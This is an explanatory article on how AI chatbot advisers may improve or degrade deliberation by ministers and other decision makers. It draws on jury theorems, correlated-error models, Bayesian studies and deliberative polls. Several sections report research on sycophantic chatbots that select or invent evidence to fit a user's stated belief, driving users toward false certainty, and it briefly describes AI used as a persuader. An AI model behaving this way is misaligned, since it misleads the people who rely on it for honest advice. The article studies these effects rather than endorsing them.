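# Could AI advisors improve or degrade the deliberation of decision makers?

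## What better and worse deliberation mean, and how they are measured

Deliberation is the weighing of arguments and evidence for and against competing options with an open mind, alone or in a group. People who make high-stakes decisions, from voters to ministers and company executives, now often do part of this weighing with a chatbot. A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language using a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge quantities of text. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether chatbots make people's reasoning better or worse. A chatbot can show a minister facts and objections they would otherwise have missed, but it can also overpraise the minister's first idea or repeat the same mistake to everyone in a meeting.

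A group's decision alone doesn't show whether an AI advisor helped it deliberate, so we need a definition of "helped" and a way to measure it. Suppose a neighbouring state shuts off a gas pipeline, and each of a cabinet's fifteen ministers discusses the problem with the same chatbot before they meet. Thirteen then vote for rationing. That vote could result if they had all learned the same true and decisive facts, if they had all received the same error, or if each had already leaned towards rationing and the chatbot had agreed.

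The cabinet is invented, but ministers do consult these systems. Ground News' *Ten Cabinet Members Use Artificial Intelligence Tools in Their Work* reports a survey by the news portal LRT, which found that ten of the 15 members of Lithuania's government use AI tools at work, including the finance and defence ministers, though not necessarily the same tool. Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, describes the public debate that followed when Ulf Kristersson told local media that he asks ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on how to run the country. Britain's technology secretary and AI minister, however, do not use chatbots for ministerial business, according to the government statement in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026), although the previous technology secretary had asked ChatGPT for policy advice.

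### The roles an AI can play

The fifteen ministers use the chatbot as a private adviser, and no colleague sees the exchange. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described such a routine to *Die Zeit*. He gives a chatbot, often Anthropic's Claude, his unsorted thoughts and asks for a structure and two or three more ideas. He then thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually four or five times, often for one to two hours a day. Yet his ministry said in response to a freedom of information request that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation in Germany and Switzerland, compares the two accounts in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* and finds it hard to see how a minister's thinking could fall outside his office. Its guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026), also mention political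 parties that develop positions with chatbots and lawmakers who take chatbots' advice on drafting legislation.

An AI is a persuader when its operator has instructed it to move people towards a chosen view. An adviser may move people just as far without that instruction, for instance through sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to favour what the user already believes or wants to hear.

A questioner prompts people to examine their own reasons. The system in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) follows strict neutrality rules. It may not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the participant's stance, apply emotional pressure, invent counterarguments just to challenge the participant, or try to make their views less extreme.

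A mediator works on what several people have already said. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, and named it after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated election. Participants write short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts candidate group statements, 32 for example. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of the predicted votes picks the winner. The participants then criticise the winning statement and the system revises it. Human moderators or other software, not this mediator, make sure that everyone gets a turn to speak.

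An AI can also take part in the group almost as a member. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares a system that contributes its own counterarguments with one that relays the dissent of minority members. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that a mediator like the Habermas Machine saves time for the human mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion evolves. Delegation removes that work, but unlike the other roles, it could let the representatives reach a well-argued position while the people they represent have not thought about the matter at all.

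### When the question has an answer

Some of what the cabinet needs to know is factual. How many days of gas are in storage? Will the pipeline reopen within a month? Here better deliberation should bring people closer to the truth, and researchers can check. For yes-or-no forecasts the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose a minister puts the chance of reopening at 80 per cent:

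- The pipeline reopens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The pipeline stays shut: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A person who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success. Of all the statements a well-calibrated minister makes with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent come true. An adviser can improve accuracy and worsen calibration at the same time. For example, a minister who is right on 70 per cent of questions and says "70 per cent" each time has an average Brier score of 0.21. If a chatbot's help raises the minister's accuracy to 75 per cent, but its fluent explanations reassure the minister enough to say "95 per cent" each time, the score worsens to about 0.23. A study of this minister would report an improvement if it counted only right answers, and harm if it measured only calibration.

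It is hard to judge a single decision by any of these measures. A careful forecaster who gives events an 80 per cent chance should be wrong one time in five, so the outcome of one gas crisis is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. Evidence on accuracy therefore comes from long series of questions with known answers, which tend to be narrower and better defined than the questions cabinets face.

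### When it has none

Whether the rationing should fall on households or factories is partly a question of values, and no later event will show who was right. For such questions, *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, uses a person's full-consideration attitude, the view they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. Attitudes towards a policy are scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. The paper defines an attitude's appropriateness for its holder as 1 minus its distance from their full-consideration attitude. If a minister is at 0.7 but would end up at 0.4 after thinking everything through, the distance is 0.3 and the appropriateness is 0.7. Deliberation is better when it raises appropriateness and worse when it lowers it.

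No survey can record a full-consideration attitude, because nobody has unlimited information or time. Political scientists have tried to simulate how people would vote if they were fully informed, but Luskin and colleagues warn that even estimating the attitude is difficult. They argue that they need only posit that it exists. This seems fair, because anyone who complains that a discussion or a chatbot distorted people's views already assumes that those views would otherwise have ended up somewhere else, and the definition makes that assumption explicit. But the definition cannot settle a dispute. If a minister's attitude moves from 0.5 to 0.8 after an hour with a chatbot, one observer can call it learning and another manipulation, and neither can measure the minister's full-consideration attitude to show who is right.

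Luskin and colleagues take it as an axiom that a person's full-consideration attitude is the one that best fits that person's own values and interests. Two ministers with different values may therefore reach different full-consideration attitudes, and perfect deliberation could leave them as far apart as before. It could also leave a minister with the same attitude but better grounds for it, if the first view was already close to the full-consideration attitude. Two people can both stand at 0.7 when one relies on a body of evidence and the other on a slogan, so it helps to measure the thinking behind an attitude as well as the attitude itself: how many considerations a person connects, how accurate the facts are, and how fairly the considerations cover both sides.

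### Three changes in a group's views

Researchers can't observe the ideal, so they mostly measure how views change from one survey to the next. Luskin and colleagues define three such changes. In the formulas below, s is the standard deviation of the group's attitudes (the usual measure of spread), m is their mean, and 1 and 2 mark before and after.

| Outcome | Formula | Above zero | Below zero |
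|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | H = s₁ − s₂ | Views draw together | Views spread out ("variegation") |
| Group polarization | P = (m₂ − m₁) × S | The mean moves towards the nearer extreme | The mean moves the other way ("moderation") |
| Domination | D = (m₂ − m₁) × R | The mean moves towards the advantaged members' initial mean | The mean moves away from it ("opposition") |

S and R only set the sign. S is +1 if the group starts above 0.5 and −1 if it starts below. R is +1 if the socially advantaged members start above the group's mean and −1 if they start below it. Luskin and colleagues count men, the better educated and the better off as advantaged, dividing education and income at the median of the whole sample. Domination in this sense is only a change of attitude, so talking at length without persuading anyone does not produce it.

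In their own example, twenty people discuss a policy. Four start at 0.6, and two start at each of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.245. After the discussion, one person has moved toward the mean from 0.2 to 0.3, another has moved from 1 to 0.9, and the other eighteen have not moved. The standard deviation is now 0.230, so H = 0.245 − 0.230 = 0.015. This is a small change, and the average H was even smaller across 21 deliberative polls, which are events in which random samples of citizens read balanced materials, talk in small groups and question experts between two surveys. The largest possible H is 0.5, for a group that starts half at 0 and half at 1 and ends in complete agreement.

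The mean in this example has not moved, so group polarization and domination are both zero. If three of the twenty instead lower their scores by 0.1, the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.585, away from the nearer extreme, and P = −0.015. If the advantaged members started at an average of 0.8, the group has also moved away from them, so D = −0.015. If they started at 0.4, the same movement counts as domination, with D = +0.015.

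The signs can mislead readers who don't also check where the group ended up. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.1 has "moderated" by this formula because it moved away from the nearer extreme, yet it ends much further from neutral than it began. A group can also overshoot its advantaged members. If they start at 0.6 and the group goes from 0.7 to 0.3, the change counts as domination even though the group ends further from their starting position than it began.

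### Why none of these is bad in itself

Social pressure moves all three measures in these directions, because people seek approval, avoid disagreement and defer to confident speakers. Learning can produce the same changes, so they are not always harmful. If the thirteen ministers agree because the storage figures leave no other reasonable option, the fall in spread is what good deliberation should produce.

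Whether honest weighing of the evidence makes a group more or less extreme depends on what shaped its views beforehand. Luskin and colleagues describe two opposing forces. Selective media and like-minded neighbours make people's views more extreme than full consideration would, and deliberation should then bring them back. Inattention and ignorance keep people near the middle of the scale on matters they have never thought about. For example, a citizen who scores 0.5 on gas storage rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, is probably uninformed rather than moderate. Once people like that learn about the issue, many of them ought to move towards an extreme, and a view near 0 or 1 may be the one the evidence supports. It therefore makes sense to forbid a questioner from trying to make people less extreme, because its designers would otherwise have to know in advance that the middle was right.

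People can agree on an action without their attitudes converging. Ministers can compromise on rationing for factories only, for example, while their attitudes stay as far apart as before. Luskin and colleagues point out that the idea of compromise presumes that such differences remain. A unanimous cabinet decision is therefore poor evidence of homogenization.

The result also depends on which group one measures, because spread within a group and distance between groups can move in opposite directions. Suppose three members of one party rate their support for a policy at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three members of a rival party rate theirs at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each party then talks only among its own members, or consults an AI adviser that agrees with it. Afterwards the first party's ratings are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, and the second's are 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75. The standard deviation within each party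 has fallen by three quarters, while across all six people it has risen slightly. Partisan polarization, the distance between the parties' average views, has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. The same change could therefore be described as AI making people think alike or as AI driving them apart, depending on whether one measures within parties or between them.

One adviser that gives everybody the same answer could instead close the gap between parties and shrink the spread across a whole government. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent consensus among officials may be only the convergence of chatbot answers, if they all prompt in similar ways, and that nobody can detect this by reviewing one person's output at a time. The measures above would show the convergence but not its cause. Distinguishing shared knowledge from correlated error (the tendency of several judges to be wrong in the same direction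 on the same question) requires questions with known answers.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism here means the combination of an extreme view, great certainty and little response to contrary evidence. A person at 0.98 on the scale who is very sure, but who would move to 0.6 on seeing a good counterargument, is not a fanatic, and neither is someone at 0.5 who will not change their view.

Most studies measure only extremity and certainty, which a questionnaire can easily record by asking people where they stand and how sure they are. To measure unresponsiveness, researchers must also present new evidence against a person's view after the conversation with the chatbot or the group, and see how far the person moves. They also need some idea of how far a reasonable person would have moved, because someone who already holds strong evidence should not shift much for a weak objection. Without this further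 stage, researchers cannot tell whether people who come out more extreme and more confident have learned a great deal or become unresponsive to evidence.

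## What formal models predict about shared and agreeable advisers

Formal models work out what follows from a few explicit assumptions about people. They can't establish how ministers treat a chatbot in practice, but they can show that a shared adviser can make every minister more accurate without making the cabinet more accurate. This is possible because voting and averaging cancel only the errors that differ from person to person. Other models show that when an adviser picks its evidence to suit the user, even a perfectly logical user can reach badly mistaken conclusions.

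### The jury theorem and its independence condition

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, meaning that learning one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 65 per cent of the time, a vote among fifteen 79 per cent, and a vote among 101 about 98 per cent.

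A secret ballot does not make voters independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never speak to each other still make correlated judgments if they heard the same witness or learned the same method. A chatbot that fifteen ministers consult in private is likewise a common cause of their judgments.

A model can restore independence by holding the shared evidence fixed, since any remaining errors are then each minister's own. But this breaks the other premise, that each minister is more likely to be right than wrong. When the shared evidence is misleading, ministers who rely on it are more often wrong than right, so enlarging the group makes the wrong verdict more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

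### One adviser behind many votes

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a model that fits a shared chatbot well. An "opinion leader" has no vote, but each voter adopts the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². A large group is certain to get the right answer only if π is below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the margin by which unaided voters are more likely to pick the right option than a wrong one. For voters who are right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, Δp is 0.2 and the limit is one sixth.

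The limit comes from cases where the leader is wrong. A voter can then be right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly alone, which has a probability of (1 − π) × 0.6. When π is above one sixth, this probability is below one half, so a large group errs whenever its leader does.

Now let the leader be a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, and let every member follow it half the time. Each member's accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The model gives these results for the group:

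| | One member | Vote among 15 | Vote among 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| Shared chatbot | 70% | 81% | 80% |
| Same individual accuracy, independent voters | 70% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The cabinet becomes slightly more accurate, but the assembly of 101 does much worse. It was almost certain to be right on its own, and now it is only as accurate as the chatbot.

A lopsided vote is also weaker evidence when the voters share an adviser. Suppose the cabinet votes 13 to 2 that the pipeline will stay shut for a month. If the ministers were each right 70 per cent of the time and independent, a majority of that size would be wrong about once in 11,000 votes. If their 70 per cent accuracy came from the shared chatbot, it would be wrong about once in 11.

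Asking several chatbots helps a minister less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 per cent of cases, yet there are at least two advisers on each side in 61 per cent of cases. Some disagreement is therefore normal among good, independent advisers. Too little suggests that they share errors, after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy. Five independent advisers that are each right 80 per cent of the time will all be wrong together on one question in 3,125, whereas five copies of one such adviser will all be wrong on one in five. Real chatbots seem to share many of their errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured an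 average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models.

### How better estimates can make a worse average

Often a group wants a number and not a verdict, such as how many days the stored gas will last. Let v be the variance of each minister's error, which is the average squared error over many such questions if nobody errs systematically high or low. Let r be the correlation between any two ministers' errors. The variance of the average of n estimates adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of size rv, and divides by n²:

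[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the group grows, the term containing n shrinks but vr stays the same, because averaging cannot remove an error that everybody shares.

Suppose nine ministers each have v = 100, a typical miss of ten days, and r = 0.1. The variance of their average is 100 × (0.1 + 0.9/9) = 20. If consulting the same chatbot halves v to 50 but raises r to 0.6, the variance of the average rises to 50 × (0.6 + 0.4/9), or about 32. Each minister's typical miss falls from ten days to about seven, but the cabinet's rises from about 4.5 days to 5.7.

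With r at 0.6, the chatbot would have to bring v below about 31 to leave this cabinet better off, which means removing more than two thirds of each minister's error variance. If it only halves v, it must keep r below about 0.33. In general, an adviser that changes v and r to v′ and r′ helps the group when

v′(r′ + (1 − r′)/n) < v(r + (1 − r)/n)

The size of the group matters as well. With the same values of v and r, the chatbot helps one, two or three people and harms any larger group:

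| Number of ministers | Variance without the chatbot | Variance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 37 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 35 |
| 9 | 20 | 32 |
| No limit | 10 | 30 |

The result in this example depends on how strongly the ministers' errors correlate before they use the chatbot. Human errors correlate too, as Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates. Spiro puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If the nine ministers had started at 0.3, their unaided average would have had a variance of about 38, and the chatbot would have improved that average. The chatbot therefore does the most damage to groups whose members bring different information and make different mistakes, which are also the groups with the most to gain from meeting.

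Another measure of the loss is the number of independent judges to which a correlated group is equivalent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this number in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and Broomell and Budescu (2009) restate it in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* as n/(1 + (n − 1)r). The nine ministers are equivalent to five independent judges before they consult the chatbot and about one and a half afterwards, although each of those is now a better judge. As n grows, the number approaches 1/r. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies this limit to panels of language models that grade text. With an average correlation of 0.49, even an infinitely large panel is equivalent to only about two independent graders.

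### When competitors share an algorithm

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision makers rely on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

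Sharing an algorithm can hurt whichever firm picks second. If both firms use it, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, that firm would reassess the remaining candidates and might find one the algorithm had underrated. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the evaluator, the added accuracy does not make up for losing this independent assessment. The second firm also does worse because its rival, using a better ranking, leaves weaker candidates.

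This proof depends on firms competing for the same people, so it does not directly apply to a cabinet that makes one joint decision. Some, including Raghavan, also doubt its practical importance. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound for a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

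Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm could combine all the information held in many separate ones. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate estimates came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. They concede that the combined version may be impractical to build, since someone must first collect all the separate information. This matters for the ministers because a general-purpose chatbot does not contain what the energy minister heard from a pipeline engineer last week. If the minister defers to the chatbot, the cabinet may never hear it.

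Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that if decision makers share an algorithm that always recommends what looks best today, they may never try the options it has underrated, and so never discover the mistake.

### Evidence that fits the user's belief

So far the adviser has made honest mistakes. A sycophantic adviser can mislead without stating anything false, if it chooses examples that suit what the user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ask what this does to a Bayesian, an ideal reasoner who revises beliefs by the rules of probability. Such a reasoner starts with a prior probability p(h) for each hypothesis h. After seeing evidence d, the reasoner's new or "posterior" probability is

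p(h | d) = p(d | h)p(h) / Σ p(d | h′)p(h′)

where the sum covers all the hypotheses h′. In words, a hypothesis gains if it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did.

The user picks a hypothesis h\*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and draws its evidence from the real world. Over many rounds the user then comes to favour the hypothesis that best matches reality. A sycophantic chatbot draws evidence from p(d | h\*), which is to say that it supplies what one would expect to see if the user were right. The user does not know this and updates as before. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might voice and the evidence that might come back, the posterior is

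Σ over d of [p(d | h)p(h) / Σ p(d | h′)p(h′)] × Σ p(d | h\*)p(h\*)

The last sum runs over the same hypotheses, with the same weights, as the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves p(h) times the sum of p(d | h) over all possible evidence. That sum is 1, so the average posterior equals the prior.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the neighbour shut the pipeline for political reasons and a 0.4 probability that the cause was a technical fault. The probability of a certain type of report is 0.8 if the cause was political and 0.2 if it was a fault.

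- If such a report arrives, the posterior is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 0.857.
- If the opposite report arrives, it is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32) = 0.273.

The minister voices the political hypothesis with probability 0.6 and the technical one with probability 0.4, so the chatbot gives the political report with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The average posterior is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6, the same as the minister's starting belief.

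The fault is that the average belief stays at 0.6 whether the cause was political or technical. With an unbiased chatbot, it would rise to 0.74 if the cause was political and fall to 0.39 if it was technical. An unchanged average across both cases would not itself be a fault, because a Bayesian's expected belief after seeing evidence equals their current belief.

Meanwhile, individual users become more certain. If a minister voices the political hypothesis for five rounds and receives four supporting reports and one opposing one, their belief in it rises from 0.6 to 0.99. If users choose which hypothesis to voice each round in proportion to their current beliefs, in the long run 60 per cent become almost certain of a political cause and 40 per cent almost certain of a technical one, again regardless of the truth. For users whose initial belief of 0.6 was well calibrated, the expected Brier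 score worsens from 0.24 to 0.48, because they have become almost certain without becoming more accurate.

The average belief stays the same only if users sometimes voice the view they think less likely. If they instead state the view they think more likely, as most people presumably would, the average posterior after one round is 0.74 even if that view is false. A group that starts with a shared leaning therefore moves further in that direction.

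The theory also assumes a chatbot that always follows the user's view. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) found that current systems range from hardly doing so in ordinary conversation to moving about 28 per cent as far as the user does.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people whom they recruited online. Participants had to discover the rule behind a set of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all three numbers are even, but this task tempts people into narrower guesses, such as "numbers that increase by two". In each of three rounds participants saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After the first round a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, under one of five sets of instructions:

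| Condition | The chatbot's instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Present even-number sequences from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Present sequences that obey the rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise and validate the participant; nothing about choosing sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Present sequences that obey the rule and fit the guess | 8.4% |
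| Default | Run the task; nothing about choosing sequences | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming examples and by 5.4 with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming examples and by 56.8 with random ones. Most people who saw random examples still failed to find the rule, so their drop in confidence was appropriate. Participants who saw confirming examples and missed the rule ended up 10.5 points more confident than they began.

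The gap of 23.6 percentage points between random examples and the default chatbot supports the theory, although Batista and Griffiths treated this comparison as exploratory. The most direct test, of the prediction that confirming examples do worse than disconfirming ones, gave weaker support because the 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant. Dropout may also have inflated the success rate in the random condition, where 16.1 per cent of participants gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8 per cent in the confirming condition. If a similar share were counted as failures, the random condition's success rate would still be about a quarter.

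No group did the task without a chatbot, and people in such tasks tend to seek confirming examples anyway, so the experiment cannot show that the default chatbot left participants worse off than they would have been alone. The task was also artificial, took a median of 5.4 minutes, and had nothing at stake. The effect might be weaker for a minister, who has strong prior beliefs about energy policy and other sources to consult, but it might also be stronger because a minister's reputation is at stake.

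### When users know that the adviser is biased

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extend the theory to longer conversations and to users who suspect flattery. Their simulated user starts undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user voices an opinion and the chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π (here the rate of sycophancy), the chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the user's opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. A "catastrophic" spiral occurs if the user becomes 99 per cent confident of the false answer.

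Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π. Among users who believe the chatbot is impartial, spirals are very rare when π is 0, significantly more frequent when π is 0.1, and happen in half of conversations when π is 1. A chatbot that invents claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, causes fewer spirals, so the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's evidence does harm beyond that of the false claims themselves.

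Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the spirals but does not end them. Each of the two facts has a 40 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore usually find a true fact that supports a false belief.

A minister who knows about the bias can correct for it. If the minister in the pipeline example knew that the chatbot always supplied what suited the stated view, its reports would carry no information and the minister would rightly stay at 0.6. If the minister knew that it did so half the time, a supporting report would raise 0.6 to only 0.71 instead of 0.86, while an opposing report would lower it to 0.375, because an opposing report from a chatbot known to flatter is stronger evidence than a supporting one. The minister would still learn from these reports, but more slowly than from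 an unbiased chatbot.

Real users do not know the rate π, so Chandra and colleagues model a user who starts out considering every value equally likely and estimates it from the conversation. These users fall into far fewer spirals, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 they still fall into significantly more than they would with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery becomes obvious and the risk falls. These users have the most trouble detecting a chatbot that flatters them using only true facts, probably because selecting facts leaves less evidence than inventing them.

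These remaining risks are small. By the rules of probability, a user who starts undecided and models the chatbot correctly will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy that the user considers possible. The model is therefore alarming mainly for ideal users who do not know about the bias. Real people may fall short of the ideal even when warned. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who continued to spiral after they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery.

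When ministers share an adviser, a different correction is needed, which no minister can make alone. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) notes that agreement is a sign of reliability only if the judgments are independent, so the cabinet has to know which advisers each minister consulted. One statistical remedy, from *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, is to ask all members for their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's. The two answers make it possible to separate shared from private information and reweight them.

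A simpler remedy is to count the chatbot's estimate only once. Suppose the chatbot is no more accurate than a single minister (v = 100), its errors are unrelated to theirs, and each of the nine ministers moves halfway towards its estimate. The variance of each minister's estimate then falls to 50, but the correlation between ministers' errors rises to 0.55 and the variance of the cabinet's average is 30, much as in the earlier example. The chatbot's estimate in effect gets half the weight in the decision. If the ministers instead write down their own estimates first and add the chatbot's as a tenth, the variance is about 17, below the 20 they would get without it.

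## What deliberative polls show

Deliberative polls survey citizens before and after they discuss an issue, so researchers can observe how people respond to evidence and to each other, which formal models have to assume. No chatbot advises the participants, but the polls are a useful benchmark for AI advisers because they show how views change when organisers work hard to encourage careful thought.

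### How a poll works

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the method, directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the usual steps:

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before anyone sees any material. Random selection reaches people who would never volunteer for a political meeting, and the survey provides a baseline.
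2. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks a briefing document for accuracy and balance. The document gives arguments for and against each proposal, including some that participants may never have heard.
3. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups, usually of ten to fifteen. Most people talk politics with those who already agree with them, and random assignment makes that unlikely.
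4. Moderators take each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing their own views. They never ask for a show of hands, because a visible majority would put pressure on everyone else.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. This gives members a shared task that nobody has to win, and the answers fill gaps in the briefing.
6. Participants complete the questionnaire again in confidence. They don't have to reach a consensus, so they gain little by going along with the crowd.

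Where possible, organisers also survey a control group that receives no briefing and holds no discussions. Any change in this group's answers shows how much participants' answers would have changed anyway, because of the news or because they took the survey twice.

### The results of 21 polls

Luskin and colleagues pooled 21 of these polls, 16 face to face and five online. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. In these polls, 5,736 people deliberated in 372 groups about 139 issues. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Luskin and colleagues calculated homogenization, group polarization and domination for each combination, using attitude scales from 0 to 1.

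| Outcome | Average | Share of group-issue pairs where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Group polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination (by gender, education, income or all three) | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

Views converged slightly more often than they diverged. Groups moved away from the nearer extreme more often than towards it. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further, whether advantage was defined by gender, education or income.

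These averages are small even though people changed their opinions. Individual attitudes changed by an average of 0.203, ignoring direction. Many of those changes offset each other, but the average view on an issue still moved by 0.092.

Luskin and colleagues infer that people changed their minds mainly by weighing the merits, because opinions changed a lot but without a consistent pattern. They reason that social pressure should make most groups score above zero on all three measures, whereas learning could move the scores in either direction.

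The inference is plausible, but an average near zero can also result from large movements in opposite directions, as it does here. A group's polarization score is the distance its average view moved, with a sign showing whether it moved towards the nearer extreme or away from it. If average views moved by about 0.09, the scores must also average at least about 0.09 when we ignore their signs, which is four times the size of the reported average. The figures would fit, for example, if 45 per cent of pairs moved 0.077 towards the nearer extreme and 55 per cent moved 0.104 away from it. These movements could reflect sound judgments on different issues or mistakes in both directions.

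Conformity and good arguments could also offset each other within a group. If conformity pushed a group 0.03 towards the extreme and good arguments pulled it back by 0.05, its score would be −0.02, close to the average that Luskin and colleagues found. Random error could also explain some of the moderation. A group that happens to score unusually high in the first survey will tend to score nearer the middle in the second, even if nobody has changed their mind. The pooled results are therefore evidence that social pressure is not a dominant force pushing most groups the same way, but it may still have had a substantial influence.

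*Deliberation and polarization* (2023) reviews 80 empirical studies. Discussions designed to be deliberative generally reduced polarization, while other group discussions more often increased it. Mixed groups and facilitators were associated with less polarization. However, few of the studies tested why deliberation had this effect, and journals may be more willing to publish positive results.

Luskin and colleagues credit the polls' reassuring results to three features: participants don't have to make a joint decision, they don't announce their positions along the way, and they are assigned to groups at random. Cabinet ministers, however, must decide together, often know each other's positions in advance, and are chosen by a prime minister. The results may therefore not carry over to them, whether or not they use a chatbot.

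### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues tried the method on some of the issues that most divide Americans. They brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaire at home. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited both groups from its national survey panel.

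Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 where at least 15 per cent of one party had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15 per cent of the other party had chosen the opposite end, and most members of each party who had an opinion were on the same side as those at their party's extreme. The table gives average ratings for five of these proposals before and after the weekend.

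| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
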